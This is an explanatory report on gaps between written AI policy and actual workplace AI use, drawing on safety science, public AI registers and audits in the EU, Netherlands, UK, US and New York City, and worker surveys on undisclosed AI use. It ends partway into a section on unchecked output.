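# AI use at work: written rules, actual practice and what oversight can see

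## The difference between prescribed work and actual work

Organisations mostly govern artificial intelligence (AI) through written documents. An employer writes a policy that names the tools staff may use, keeps a list of them (an AI inventory, or register), and sets out when a person has to check the software's output. Regulators increasingly rely on the same documents. People's day-to-day use of AI can differ from what the documents describe, and much of it happens where the people who wrote them cannot see it, such as in a browser tab, on a private phone, or inside an approved program to which the supplier has since added new features.

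Safety science, the study of how accidents happen and how organisations prevent them, distinguishes *work-as-imagined* from *work-as-done*. Work-as-imagined is what people, usually at a distance, assume about how others do or should do their work. Work-as-done is what people actually do. The terms developed around factories, cockpits and hospitals, and the research behind them is decades older than chatbots. It is relevant to AI because researchers in those fields have already argued at length over what to do when practice departs from the rule, including whether to change the practice or the rule.

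### From French ergonomics to resilience engineering

In 1955 the psychologists André Ombredane and Jean-Marie Faverge published *L'analyse du travail* ("The Analysis of Work"). They told analysts to separate what a job demands from how the workers they are observing meet those demands. An engineer can describe what a machine operator's job demands, but only someone who has watched the operator can describe how the operator does it.

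Later writers often credit Ombredane and Faverge's book with the terms *travail prescrit* and *travail réalisé*, prescribed and realised work. Steven Shorrock, a psychologist and ergonomist at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, did so in a 2016 blog post whose opening appears in Hodges' Model's *Fallacies of Work as Imagined* (2019). The book makes the distinction but does not use the modern terms. Shorrock also suggests that the idea goes back to accident analysts in the 1940s, who compared the cockpit as designers imagined it with the cockpit as pilots operated it.

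Jacques Leplat and Jean-Michel Hoc gave the idea its standard French form in 1983 by distinguishing task from activity. A task is a goal that a person has to reach under given conditions, so it implies an instruction. Activity is whatever the person brings into play to carry out that instruction. A finished task therefore reveals little about the activity behind it. A clerk who hands in a correct ledger has done the task, whether the clerk added up the columns or a friend did.

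The English terms came into wide use with resilience engineering, a school of safety research from the mid-2000s that studies how people and organisations adapt to disturbance and keep going. In *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, Hollnagel (2017), one of the school's founders, says the terms were part of its first discussions and traces their origin to Ombredane and Faverge. His definition of work-as-done covers both single cases and routines, so it includes an employee who once pasted a contract into a chatbot and a team that does so every Friday.

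Hollnagel does not expect imagined and actual work ever to match perfectly, more because of conditions than because of people. Every plan for work assumes a certain number of staff, a certain amount of time and equipment that functions. Makers of computer chips and medicines come close to controlling these conditions because small discrepancies cost them so much. Most industries cannot control them that closely, and he suspects that most should not want to.

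Hollnagel also separates two kinds of imagined work. In what he calls the egocentric case, people imagine their own work. They arrive in the morning with a plan, discover by eleven that it will not hold, and change either the plan or the work. The correction is easy because the person with the plan is also doing the job. In the allocentric case, people imagine what others will do at another time and place. Someone who writes a procedure in a head office has little time, patchy and partly outdated information, and no point at which the mismatch becomes clear. Hollnagel thinks such people do their best, but a wrong picture of other people's work can survive for years because nothing corrects it.

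### Four kinds of work

Two terms are too few because they leave out the written rule and what workers say about themselves. Shorrock's 2016 post uses four terms. In Patient Safety Learning's *reflection on the varieties of human work*, a patient safety manager in the English health service quotes and discusses his account of each.

Work-as-imagined is someone's mental picture of the work, which Shorrock calls "a gross simplification". Work-as-prescribed is the work as set down in laws, policies, procedures, checklists and job descriptions. The people who write these can rarely cover every aspect of a job, and they tend to assume better staffing and more time than the workplace has. Work-as-disclosed is what people say or write about the work they do, which they tailor to their audience and the consequences they expect. Work-as-done is the work people actually do. It is hard to study, partly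 because people behave differently when observed.

The four overlap but are not identical, and problems usually come from how they interact. Craig McIlhenny, a consultant urological surgeon, describes a case in HindSight's *More Views from Elsewhere* (2017), a collection of clinicians' short accounts in Eurocontrol's safety magazine. Operating theatres that use lasers must have a written laser safety policy. A supervisor from a distant site, who doesn't know local practice, usually writes it when the hospital buys the laser, and nobody updates it. Where the policy is impractical, the theatre team works around it. When the supervisor visits, the staff say that everyone follows the rules exactly. The supervisor leaves more misinformed than before, because the visit seems to confirm a false belief. If an accident happens, the team is held to the outdated policy.

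In the same collection, Carl Horsley, an intensive care doctor, reports on the 2,184 policies, procedures and guidelines in his organisation. About 28% were out of date, and nearly 19% had been opened fewer than five times, including by the people who wrote them. Horsley thinks staff often write such documents to satisfy outside agencies, so that after an incident the organisation can say it had a policy. These are individual accounts that the editors chose to illustrate a model, so they show that such things happen but not how often.

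Shorrock has since named the recurring patterns. In *Whose Work is it Anyway?*, a published talk, Shorrock (2019) uses "Taboo" for work that people do but do not disclose, and that others usually neither prescribe nor imagine. "P.R. and Subterfuge" is work that people disclose but do not do. Undisclosed use of an unapproved chatbot fits "Taboo", and a human check that exists only as a signature fits "P.R. and Subterfuge". *Work-as-Done, Proxies & Archetypes* (Shorrock, 2024) expands the list to ten kinds of work, including work-as-measured and work-as-observed, and treats all the others as proxies for work-as-done. Computer logs are work-as-measured, so they are only a proxy for what people do. A log can show that an employee opened an AI service at 10.40 without showing what the employee did with the answer.

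### An example from medicine: the missing vital signs

In sepsis, the body's response to infection damages its own tissues and organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the early symptoms are vague. Guidelines have therefore recommended that family doctors (general practitioners, or GPs) take a fixed set of six observations when they suspect sepsis: pulse, temperature, blood pressure, breathing rate, blood oxygen and level of consciousness. Hospital staff can combine the six into a single early warning score.

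For *Participatory design of an improvement intervention*, McNab, Freestone and colleagues (2018) held 15 interviews with 22 people in one Scottish health board, from GPs to receptionists, and reviewed the records of patients whom GPs had sent to hospital with infections. Where the clinician suspected sepsis, the records included all six observations for 2 of 11 patients seen in normal hours and 10 of 29 seen out of hours. Clinicians nearly always recorded temperature, but they recorded blood pressure for only 6 of the 11 and 20 of the 29.

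The samples are small, and only 8 of the 20 practices approached sent in data. The in-hours figures come from the admission letters, so a GP who took a reading but left it out of the letter counts as not having recorded it. Even so, a full set of readings was the exception in this health board.

The GPs had reasons for not following the guideline. One described a home visit to a shaky patient on chemotherapy and said, "from the moment I walked in I knew I was admitting him." This doctor took the man's temperature and pulse and sent him to hospital, because four more readings would not have changed the decision. Other reasons came from working conditions that the guideline did not account for. Community nurses said they carried neither thermometers nor oxygen monitors. One GP explained that the out-of-hours computer form for recording observations came up back in the car, after the decision.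 Clinicians used it for 5 patients out of 50. Some GPs had never seen the new guidelines.

The GPs also had a faulty picture, because they were imagining other people's work at a distance, as head offices do. Hospital staff wanted the readings when the patient arrived, and most GPs did not know it. McNab and colleagues mapped the whole system with a method that Hollnagel devised, and found that recording observations affected four later steps, including the handover to the hospital and the assessment there. A shortcut that did no harm in the patient's living room could cause problems in the emergency department, where the GP would never see them.

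A manager who saw only the figure of 2 in 11 might reasonably require all six readings for every patient and have the records audited. One GP dreaded this: "people want every box ticked." The GP pictured a patient with a sore throat who is found two days later to have quinsy, an abscess beside the tonsil, and an inspector who asks why the notes contain no oxygen reading. McNab and colleagues did not measure what an audit would do. In *Guideline developers are not the only experts*, the paediatric emergency doctor Roland (2018) reasoned that under a universal rule, GPs would probably record odd readings in patients they would once have sent home safely, and the protocol would then send those patients for investigation. The rule would probably also pick up some people who looked well but had sepsis.

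Testimony from elsewhere in medicine suggests that a ticked box does not always mean the task was done with care. Alastair Williamson, a consultant anaesthetist, writes in HindSight that teams in the British health service appear to use the surgical safety checklist for every patient, but that for some it becomes a token exercise. Managers assume that every team uses it properly. An auditor who counts completed checklists could not tell a careful team from a careless one.

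In the Scottish project, hospital staff who take a GP's telephone call now routinely ask for all six readings, a gentler approach than an audit. The GP can still decide that a reading is not worth taking, but now knows that the person taking the call wants it.

### Violation or information

One possible reaction to the sepsis figures is that GPs were breaking the guideline and somebody should stop them. Hollnagel links this view to the time-and-motion studies of a century ago, which treated the plan as right and practice as a less effective version of it. *Safety II professionals*, by Provan, Woods and colleagues, calls the corresponding style of management centralised control. Managers who use it try to bring work into line with the plan and eliminate deviations. Hollnagel calls this approach Safety-I.

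The alternative, which Provan and colleagues call guided adaptability and Hollnagel calls Safety-II, starts from the observation that work nearly always goes well, partly because people adjust. Hollnagel wants managers to find out what shapes the work and keep its variation "within acceptable limits". He would not force practice to fit the plan, nor would he rewrite the plan to fit practice, since practice will have changed by the time the new plan is ready. The gap between the two is then "a source of information about how work is actually done". The missing thermometers are a good example, since discipline could not have produced readings from nurses who had nothing to take them with.

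Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of this position. In 2006 she co-edited the founding collection on resilience engineering with Hollnagel. She set out her objections in *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) and, at greater length and with healthcare in mind, in *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026). She argues, among other things, that no industry ever worked in the purely reactive way that Hollnagel calls Safety-I. Haavik (2021), who takes no side, notes in *Debates and politics in safety science* that the label is Hollnagel's own and that few people outside his camp use it.

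Leveson's argument about learning is more relevant to AI. Someone skips a step in a procedure to save time, nothing bad happens, and they conclude that the step was unnecessary. But accidents are rare, so a long run without one is likely even if the step matters. If a check would catch a harmful error once in a thousand cases, a person who skips it a hundred times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing go wrong. Her own example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that hospital staff used hundreds of times before a design flaw, together with changes in how operators worked, led to a massive overdose.

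She also describes a nurse who had never given a particular drug before a certain sort of operation, because patients did not need it. Then the hospital introduced a new kind of surgery for which they did, so what had worked before was no longer a guide. Nobody told the nurse, the usual handover conversation with the doctor did not cover the drug, and everyone thought someone else was giving it. The same failure happened three times before investigators looked at the system as a whole.

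Leveson writes that people "usually vary their performance for very good reasons", and that engineers count on operators not to follow an unsafe procedure blindly. She also warns that employees whose employer rewards strict adherence may follow a standard literally and miss its purpose. Where organisations rewarded the groups with the fewest accidents, staff reported fewer incidents while serious accidents increased. She recommends designing the system so that ordinary variation does no harm, and constraining people only where variation could be disastrous, as airlines do when they require pilots to lock the cockpit door.

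Cooper (2020), a safety consultant, criticizes Safety-II on different grounds in the position paper *The Emperor has no clothes*. Cooper found no peer-reviewed evidence that Safety-II and related approaches reduce injuries, and no practical methods that were new. This weakens the claim that the approach is proven to make workplaces safer, but not the simpler claim that practice departs from procedure. McNab and colleagues counted such departures.

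Surfing Complexity's *safe by design* (2020) answers from the resilience side that depending on human adaptation is unavoidable, because designs are always incomplete and operators have to fill the gaps. These adaptations usually help but occasionally contribute to an accident, and because investigators arrive after accidents, they tend to notice only the harmful ones. Hollnagel also claims less than his critics sometimes suppose. According to a Flight Safety Foundation account, he does not suggest that Safety-I practices are holding progress back, and he presents Safety-I and Safety-II as complementary.

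By 2022 the argument had become a recognised dispute, and *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II* (Aven, 2022) describes Hollnagel and Leveson as its leading figures. Despite the labels, they disagree about less than it seems. Both accept that people adjust their work with good reason, and both want limits on the adjustment. The hard part is knowing where the limits lie, and Leveson is more convincing on this, because a manager cannot tell from a year without accidents how close to the limits people have been working. But her method, like his, depends on knowing what people do, since she wants continuing oversight to check that designers' assumptions still hold once a system is in use. A manager who has only the organisation's paperwork cannot follow either approach.

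### Three gaps in the use of AI

Shadow AI is AI that people use for work without their organisation's approval or outside its governance. The name comes from shadow IT, an older term for hardware, software and online services that staff use for work without the IT department's approval, such as a personal file-sharing account for documents too big to email or an unofficial spreadsheet for managing a department's budget. Opinion on shadow IT divided along the lines already described, with security teams seeing it as a breach and others as evidence that the official tools were not good enough.

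AI makes the older problem harder to contain. A chatbot needs no installation and often no budget, so purchasing and IT staff may never come across it. Suppliers also add AI features to programs that a company approved years ago, so an organisation can acquire an AI system without anyone there deciding to. The finished email or analysis may carry no trace of how its author made it. Leplat and Hoc's distinction between task and activity applies here, because the task looks complete while the activity stays out of sight.

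Shadow AI is only part of the difference between AI on paper and AI in practice. Three gaps are worth distinguishing because they have different causes and show up in different evidence.

The *tool gap* is the difference between the AI tools that an organisation has approved and listed and the AI tools that its people use. The useful measure is coverage, the share of the tools in use, or of the use itself, that the inventory includes. If a company lists its one official assistant but misses thirty small tools that a few people open occasionally, coverage is very low by number of tools but perhaps quite high by amount of use. An inventory is also work-as-disclosed, because its compilers can include only what staff, suppliers and departments have told them or what they have found themselves.

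The *use gap* is the difference between the tasks an approved tool was assessed for and the tasks staff use it for. For example, a company approves an assistant for drafting marketing copy, and a recruiter starts using it to rank job applicants. The inventory entry is still accurate, but the risk assessment covers a different task. The gap can grow further with AI agents, software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and carries them out with tools, because one team may use a product only to read a calendar while another uses it to send payments. Closing the tool gap can widen the use gap, because staff who lose access to unapproved tools may take the same tasks to the approved one.

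The *review gap* is the difference between the human review a rule requires and the review that takes place. Human review means that a person checks AI output or actions before they take effect. Of the three gaps, this one is closest to the surgical checklist example. A reviewer may read a draft closely, skim it, or press "approve" on forty drafts in a row, and the record can look the same each time. A scan of company laptops can turn up an unlisted program, but it will not show whether anyone read the program's output. To find that out, somebody has to watch reviewers work, as airlines do with observers on routine flights, or plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

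## What AI rules require organisations to declare, and what audits of the lists found

Few AI rules begin with a regulator who goes looking for systems. Most begin with an organisation that declares its own, and what the regulator can do afterwards depends on that declaration. The details differ between Brussels, London and New York, but the steps are much the same:

1. Someone in charge learns that the organisation uses the system.
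2. They add it to a list.
3. They classify its risk, usually by looking at what the organisation uses it for.
4. If the risk is high enough, they assess what could go wrong and for whom.
5. They make a named person responsible for the system.
6. That person monitors how it performs.
7. If it causes harm, they report the incident to the supplier or a regulator.

Each step depends on the one before, so if nobody lists a system, nobody classifies, assesses or monitors it. The omission doesn't show in the paperwork. A company that uses forty systems but lists only ten can classify, assess and monitor those ten, then truthfully report that every system on its list has passed every check.

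A listed system can also escape oversight at a later stage. For example, this happens when the recruiter uses the marketing assistant to rank job applicants, because the assistant's risk class is still based on marketing.

A list can omit an AI system for three reasons. The organisation may not know that it uses the system, as can happen when a supplier adds AI to existing software. It may know about the system but not have recorded it. Or the rules may deliberately exempt it. Someone has to search for the unknown systems and ask the owners of the unrecorded ones to record them, while the exempt ones will be listed only if the policy changes.

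Auditors mostly find AI systems that are unrecorded or exempt. They tend to start from the list itself or from a questionnaire, and neither can include systems the organisation doesn't know about. Scans of networks and devices can find such systems, but none of the audits below used them.

### The EU AI Act in December 2026

The EU AI Act bans a few uses of AI, sets strict duties for uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, and sets few duties for the rest. It divides these duties between the provider, usually the company that developed the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it under its own authority.

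Under Articles 26 and 27, an organisation that deploys a high-risk system has to follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of human oversight, monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. An employer has to tell workers before it uses such a system on them. Public bodies, and some private ones, also have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights.

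Article 49 of the EU AI Act requires providers to register most high-risk systems in an EU database, and public authorities to register their own use of them. Private deployers do not have to register, so if a bank scores borrowers with a system it bought, the database lists only the supplier. The Act also does not require organisations to keep a complete internal list of their AI, although a deployer can hardly know whether it has high-risk systems without one.

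Most of these duties do not apply yet. The main date for high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed it through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Two law firms' guides, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, give the current timetable.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | 2 February 2025 |
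| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| New bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

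In December 2026, an ordinary employer must avoid the banned uses and be open about chatbots and deepfakes. It must still promote AI literacy among staff, though Cooley notes that the new wording requires less proof from individual organisations. It has no duties yet over the software that screens its job applicants.

Some high-risk AI systems may still be missing from the EU database in December 2027. According to Orrick, a high-risk system that reaches the EU market before that date comes under the rules only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Cooley adds that the exemption applies by type and model, so a supplier can go on selling identical copies. A hiring tool bought in 2026 could be used for years without entering the database. Systems for public authorities are not exempt indefinitely.

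The start date of the registration duty is less clear. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, describes the delay as covering sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The registration duty, Article 49, is in section 5. But section 1 contains the test for what counts as high-risk, so there is presumably nothing to register until that test applies.

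Under EU rules, a provider can decide for itself that a system used in a high-risk area is not high-risk. It might do so because the system performs only a narrow procedural task, for example. The European Commission wanted to free these providers from registering in the EU database, but the Parliament and the Council refused. The providers still have to register, through a simpler procedure, which gives outsiders a record to check. Under the British and New York rules, an organisation that decides its tool is out of scope usually leaves no public record of the decision.

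The recruiter's case comes under Article 25. A company takes on the provider's duties, including registration, if it gives an AI system a new purpose that makes the system high-risk. Ranking job applicants is a high-risk purpose. Once the rules apply, one recruiter's shortcut could therefore make a company the legal provider of a high-risk system without its legal department knowing.

The Omnibus also clarifies the power of the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, to inspect companies remotely and on site. On-site inspectors need not rely on what a company declares. But the office's exclusive remit covers AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities oversee most employers' use of AI.

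### The Dutch register: 22 systems out of 433

The Netherlands has a public algorithm register, in which government bodies describe the algorithms they use. In 2024 the state's independent auditor checked the register against a second list it had obtained, which made the audit unusually informative.

For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 organisations, including ministries, the police and the tax service, to list the AI systems they were using, were testing or had tested in the previous five years. All 70 answered. Together they declared 433 systems, of which 120 were in use, 167 were ongoing experiments and 141 had ended. Only 22 systems, or 5%, were in the public register.

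With only 5% of the systems registered, an outsider could learn little from the register at the time, but that figure does not measure rule-breaking. According to the full Dutch report, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), organisations did not have to register every system, and national policy gave them until the end of 2025 to publish the ones with a significant impact. A third of the 433 systems had already ended. If all 22 registered systems were among the 120 in use, the register would have covered 18% of those in use.

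The auditors also checked whether the declared systems had gone through later steps such as risk assessment, and many had not. Organisations had assessed the risks of 132 of the 287 systems in use or under test. They had not done so for 81, and did not know whether they had for the other 74. A third of the systems that the organisations themselves classed as high-risk had no assessment. The auditors did not examine the quality of the assessments.

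The risk classifications were also questionable. The organisations put 155 of the 287 systems in the lowest class, minimal risk, and 30 in the high-risk class. The Court points out that a lower class brings fewer duties, which gives organisations a reason to choose it. Three organisations that used AI to compare fingerprints put it in three different classes: minimal, limited and high risk. The Act classifies systems by purpose, so all three may be correct if they used it for different purposes. But a regulator who searched for high-risk systems would have found only one of the three.

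The list of 433 systems was also a declaration. The auditors queried blank fields but did not test whether the answers were correct or complete. They left out military and national security systems, as well as AI that officials used individually, such as ChatGPT on a personal account. NL Times' *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems; risks often unclear* (2024) mentioned the exclusion of individual use, but it is easy to overlook next to the 5% figure. The audit therefore left out the most familiar kind of shadow AI. It compared what organisations published with what they knew about, which is a good way to find unrecorded systems.

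Interviews with 11 of the organisations suggest that some may have AI systems they don't know about. One interviewee said that IT systems increasingly contain AI components, so there was a real chance of bringing in AI unknowingly. Organisations had bought 29% of the 287 systems from outside suppliers. No organisation declared that it was using a prohibited system, but a few told the auditors, only months before the ban took effect, that they could not be sure they had none.

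The end-of-2025 deadline has passed, but the 2024 count is too early to show whether ministries met it. According to the report, EU law was expected to require registration of high-risk systems from 2026. The high-risk rules have been postponed, so for now the duty to use the Dutch register rests mainly on national policy.

### Britain's record-keeping standard

Britain's counterpart is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). Each ATRS record describes an algorithmic tool, who is responsible for it and how it affects decisions, and appears on a public government website. The government launched the standard in 2021 and made it compulsory for central departments in February 2024.

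The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires a record for any tool that either significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. The requirement applies from the pilot stage. It covers departments and those arm's-length bodies (agencies that operate at some distance from ministers) that serve or regularly deal with the public.

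The policy gives examples of what is in and out of scope. Handwriting recognition software needs a record if it digitises application forms for a public service, because misreadings could harm an applicant, but not if it digitises an archive. A civil servant's use of Microsoft Copilot to summarise internal meetings is out of scope, while a tool that summarises the public's submissions for officials who will decide something is in scope. Tying the duty to the effect on people makes sense in principle, but the same civil servant could move into scope in an afternoon by pasting letters from the public into the same software instead of meeting notes.

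Departments can omit a tool entirely for security reasons. They must consider how they would respond if someone requested the record under freedom of information law. They leave out any details they would withhold, and publish nothing if they would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists.

Under the guidance in the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), each department has a single contact, whose job includes mapping the tools in scope. A lead for each record then gathers information from the team that uses the tool and from the supplier, fills in a template and gets clearance, perhaps from legal, ethics and communications staff as well as senior managers. Most teams need three to five hours to write the record once they have the information. A department can therefore easily know about a tool for months without having a record of it.

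In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments*, a minister describes the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) as a policy mandate rather than a legal requirement, and says the government enforces it partly through its controls on digital spending. Teams whose spending requests the government rates as high-risk have to explain how they will meet the standard, but the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) says that answering "no" does not mean automatic rejection. The check may also miss free chatbots and features that suppliers switch on in software a department already has, because these may never need a spending request.

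In March 2024, the National Audit Office found that only 8 of 32 organisations said they always or usually complied with the standard, Computer Weekly reported. The public website held seven records at the time. The standard had been compulsory for about a month, so these figures reflect voluntary use more than defiance.

MPs returned to the subject a year later. The Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) counted 33 records as of January 2025, concluded that slow progress was putting public trust at risk, and asked the science and technology department to report on compliance within six months. The department agreed that more records should be public. The committee knew that 37% of the 87 public bodies in the audit office's survey had deployed AI, but it had no count of how many tools needed a record, so it could not say how many records were missing.

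The number of records then rose quickly, to 59 in May 2025 according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and to more than 70 by July according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). In November 2025 another minister told Parliament that there were "over 36". That figure was probably out of date, and if so, the department in charge of the list misinformed Parliament about its length. By April 2026 the total had reached 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, which is undated but appears to be later, has 136 records from 73 bodies, an average of fewer than two each.

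The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* says that by the end of 2025 departments, though not their arm's-length bodies, had published records for every tool "currently identified" as in scope as of March that year. It says this gives "a full picture" of algorithms in central government services. Departments did clear a backlog of known tools, but "a full picture" claims too much, because the target covered only tools they had identified nine months earlier. If a department's contact had overlooked a tool, it was missing from both the target and the result.

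When asked in February 2026 whether the government keeps or plans a register of AI systems across government, a minister pointed to the ATRS (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). The standard is the closest thing Britain has to such a register, but by design it excludes the AI that civil servants use internally for ordinary office work.

### The US federal inventories

A December 2020 executive order required US civilian agencies to list their uses of AI every year. The lists contain "use cases" rather than products, so a single program can appear several times, once for each purpose. They are therefore more likely than a list of software to reveal a use gap, if agencies report each new purpose.

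The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published the first big check of the inventories in December 2023. It examined the fiscal year 2022 inventories that agencies had sent to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office. Of the 20 agencies that reported any AI, 5 gave comprehensive information on every use and 15 sent incomplete or inaccurate data. Washington Technology's *Agencies have over 1,200 AI uses planned or in operation, watchdog finds* (2023) reports that the faults included empty fields, duplicates and items that turned out not to be AI.

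Of the more than 1,200 AI uses that agencies listed, GAO counted 228 in production. A further 516 were only planned, and another 151 had answers that the official guidance did not provide for, such as "exploratory". The stage of the remaining 346, more than a quarter of the total, was unknown, so a regulator could not have told from these lists how many systems were in operation.

All these defects are in the lists themselves. An auditor can find an empty field by reading an inventory, but can't find a use that the agency never entered. Fiscal year 2022 ended in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the errors had little to do with staff quietly using chatbots. Agencies struggled to describe AI that they had planned, bought or built themselves.

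According to *GAO Report* (2023), a summary by the privacy campaign group EPIC, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies and told 15 agencies to update their inventories. The budget office has since rewritten its guidance in Memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025), which keeps the annual inventory and requires agencies to publish a version of it. The memorandum also adds safeguards for "high-impact" uses, broadly those where AI output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. GAO's findings concern lists several rounds old, so they are better evidence of problems in new inventories than of the quality of current ones.

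GAO has itself relied on the lists. For a later report on generative AI, which produces text and images, it selected 12 agencies that had publicly reported using or planning to use the technology. It reviewed the inventories of 11, because the twelfth, the Department of Defense, is exempt from the inventory requirement. This was a reasonable way to study how agencies use generative AI and what difficulties they meet, but it excluded any agency that used the technology without reporting it.

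### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City regulates private employers without keeping a central list of their tools. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose candidates for jobs or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer that uses such a tool must commission an independent audit each year that compares how the tool selects or scores people by sex, race and ethnicity, and must post a summary on its website. It must also tell candidates that it will use the tool and that they can request another process. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

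The city's definition leaves a good deal to the employer. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer that concludes its recruiters treat the score as one of several equally weighted factors has nothing to audit or publish. Whether that conclusion is true depends on how recruiters use the score when they are busy, and the public gets no notice that the employer considered the question.

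The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and has relied mainly on complaints. This works badly because rejected applicants can hardly complain about a tool they don't know the employer used, and they would learn about it from the notice the law requires. An employer that ignores the law entirely therefore attracts fewer complaints than one that complies in part.

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and in December 2025 called its enforcement ineffective. Auditors telephoned the city's 311 helpline with questions about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. They also rechecked 32 published bias audits that the department had reviewed for compliance, and found at least 17 potential violations where the department had found one problem. The department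 had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The auditors found "potential" violations, and the department might have cleared some of them after investigating. But the difference between 1 and 17 is too large to be explained by borderline cases, and it shows that a regulator can have the right documents and still miss problems in them. Neither figure estimates how many employers break the law, because the 32 could not include an employer that had published nothing.

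The law remains in force. In August 2026, lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) were still warning employers about the enforcement gaps that the Comptroller had found, and about an Illinois law that has required notices about AI in employment decisions since January. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and automated hiring tools affect employees. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly and, where appropriate, to interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. A demonstration would let inspectors see the software in use, which a posted summary cannot do, although they would first have to know which employers to visit.

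## What employees and employers say in surveys

Surveys of workers can reveal AI tools that are missing from an organisation's list. Universities, consultancies and software companies have run such surveys, mostly as online questionnaires. The answers are still work-as-disclosed, but because workers are answering a stranger who cannot discipline them, they may admit things that never reach an inventory.

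Surveys leave little doubt that many workers use AI their employer has not approved, but they cannot establish how many. In Britain alone, the share who admit to it ranges from almost one in ten to 71%, mostly because the surveys asked different questions of different groups of people.

### A study of workers in 47 countries

The most detailed results come from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a University of Melbourne study that the consultancy KPMG helped fund. Between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, the researchers surveyed 48,340 adults online in 47 countries, about 1,000 in each. They asked the 32,352 who had jobs a separate set of questions about work.

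The researchers asked these workers how often they "intentionally use AI tools, including generative AI tools". The word "intentionally" was meant to exclude AI that runs unnoticed, such as an email filter. The much-quoted 58% who use AI at work "on a regular basis" includes everyone who used it at least once every few months. Only 31% used it weekly or daily, while 73% used it at least a few times a year and 27% never did.

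The 58% is also not a share of the world's workers, because each country's sample was of similar size and Latvia counts for about as much as India. Use was higher in emerging economies (72%) than in advanced ones (49%). Although the report calls all its workers employees, 16% were self-employed and 7% owned a business. These people have no manager to hide anything from, so the figures for workers with a manager could be somewhat higher.

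Gillespie and colleagues then asked the AI users where they got their tools, allowing more than one answer. Free public tools were the most common source, at 70%, compared with 42% for tools from the employer and 18% for public tools the worker paid for. The first two figures add up to more than 100%, so at least 12% used both. The answers don't show whether the employer objected. The 70% would include both a worker whose manager recommended the free version of ChatGPT and one who used it in secret.

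Other questions were about behaviour closer to rule-breaking. The table gives the share of AI users who admitted each behaviour at all and the share who said they did it at least sometimes.

| What AI users said about their work | Ever | Sometimes or more often |
|---|---|---|
| Put in less effort because they could rely on AI | 72% | 51% |
| Relied on AI output without evaluating it | 66% | 42% |
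| Saw or heard of people using AI inappropriately | 63% | 43% |
| Avoided revealing that they had used AI | 61% | 42% |
| Presented AI content as their own | 55% | 39% |
| Uploaded company information to a public AI tool | 48% | 34% |
| Used AI in ways that broke policies or guidelines | 44% | 31% |

The left-hand column includes everyone who did not answer "never", so someone who broke a guideline once, two years earlier, counts the same as someone who breaks it every morning.

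### Where the 57% comes from

The study's most widely quoted figure is not in the table. According to the report, 57% of employees have used AI in "non-transparent ways", which include presenting AI content as their own or avoiding revealing their use. This can't be the share who had done at least one of the two, as most readers would assume, because the share for one of them was 61%. It can't be the share who had done both either, because that could be no more than 55%.

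The 57% figure is almost certainly an average. The chart behind the table has eleven questions and an overall line, which averages the answers to all eleven: 44% never, 18% rarely and 38% sometimes or more often. If Gillespie and colleagues treated the two questions about openness in the same way, the average of 61% and 55% would be 58%, and rounding could explain the one-point difference. The 57% would then be a fair summary of the two answers, but it would not describe any group of people.

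Press coverage distorted the finding further. Melbourne Business School's list of coverage includes an article with a headline claiming that researchers asked almost 50,000 people about AI and that over half of workers said they hide it "from their bosses". The almost 50,000 include people without jobs, who did not answer the questions about work. The question about avoiding disclosure did not mention bosses, so a consultant who kept AI use from a client could truthfully have said yes.

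These questions concern people who use AI at work. If that means the 73% who use it at least a few times a year, then 61% of users is about 45% of all workers, and the 44% who broke a policy are about 32% of all workers.

### Unchecked output and broken rules

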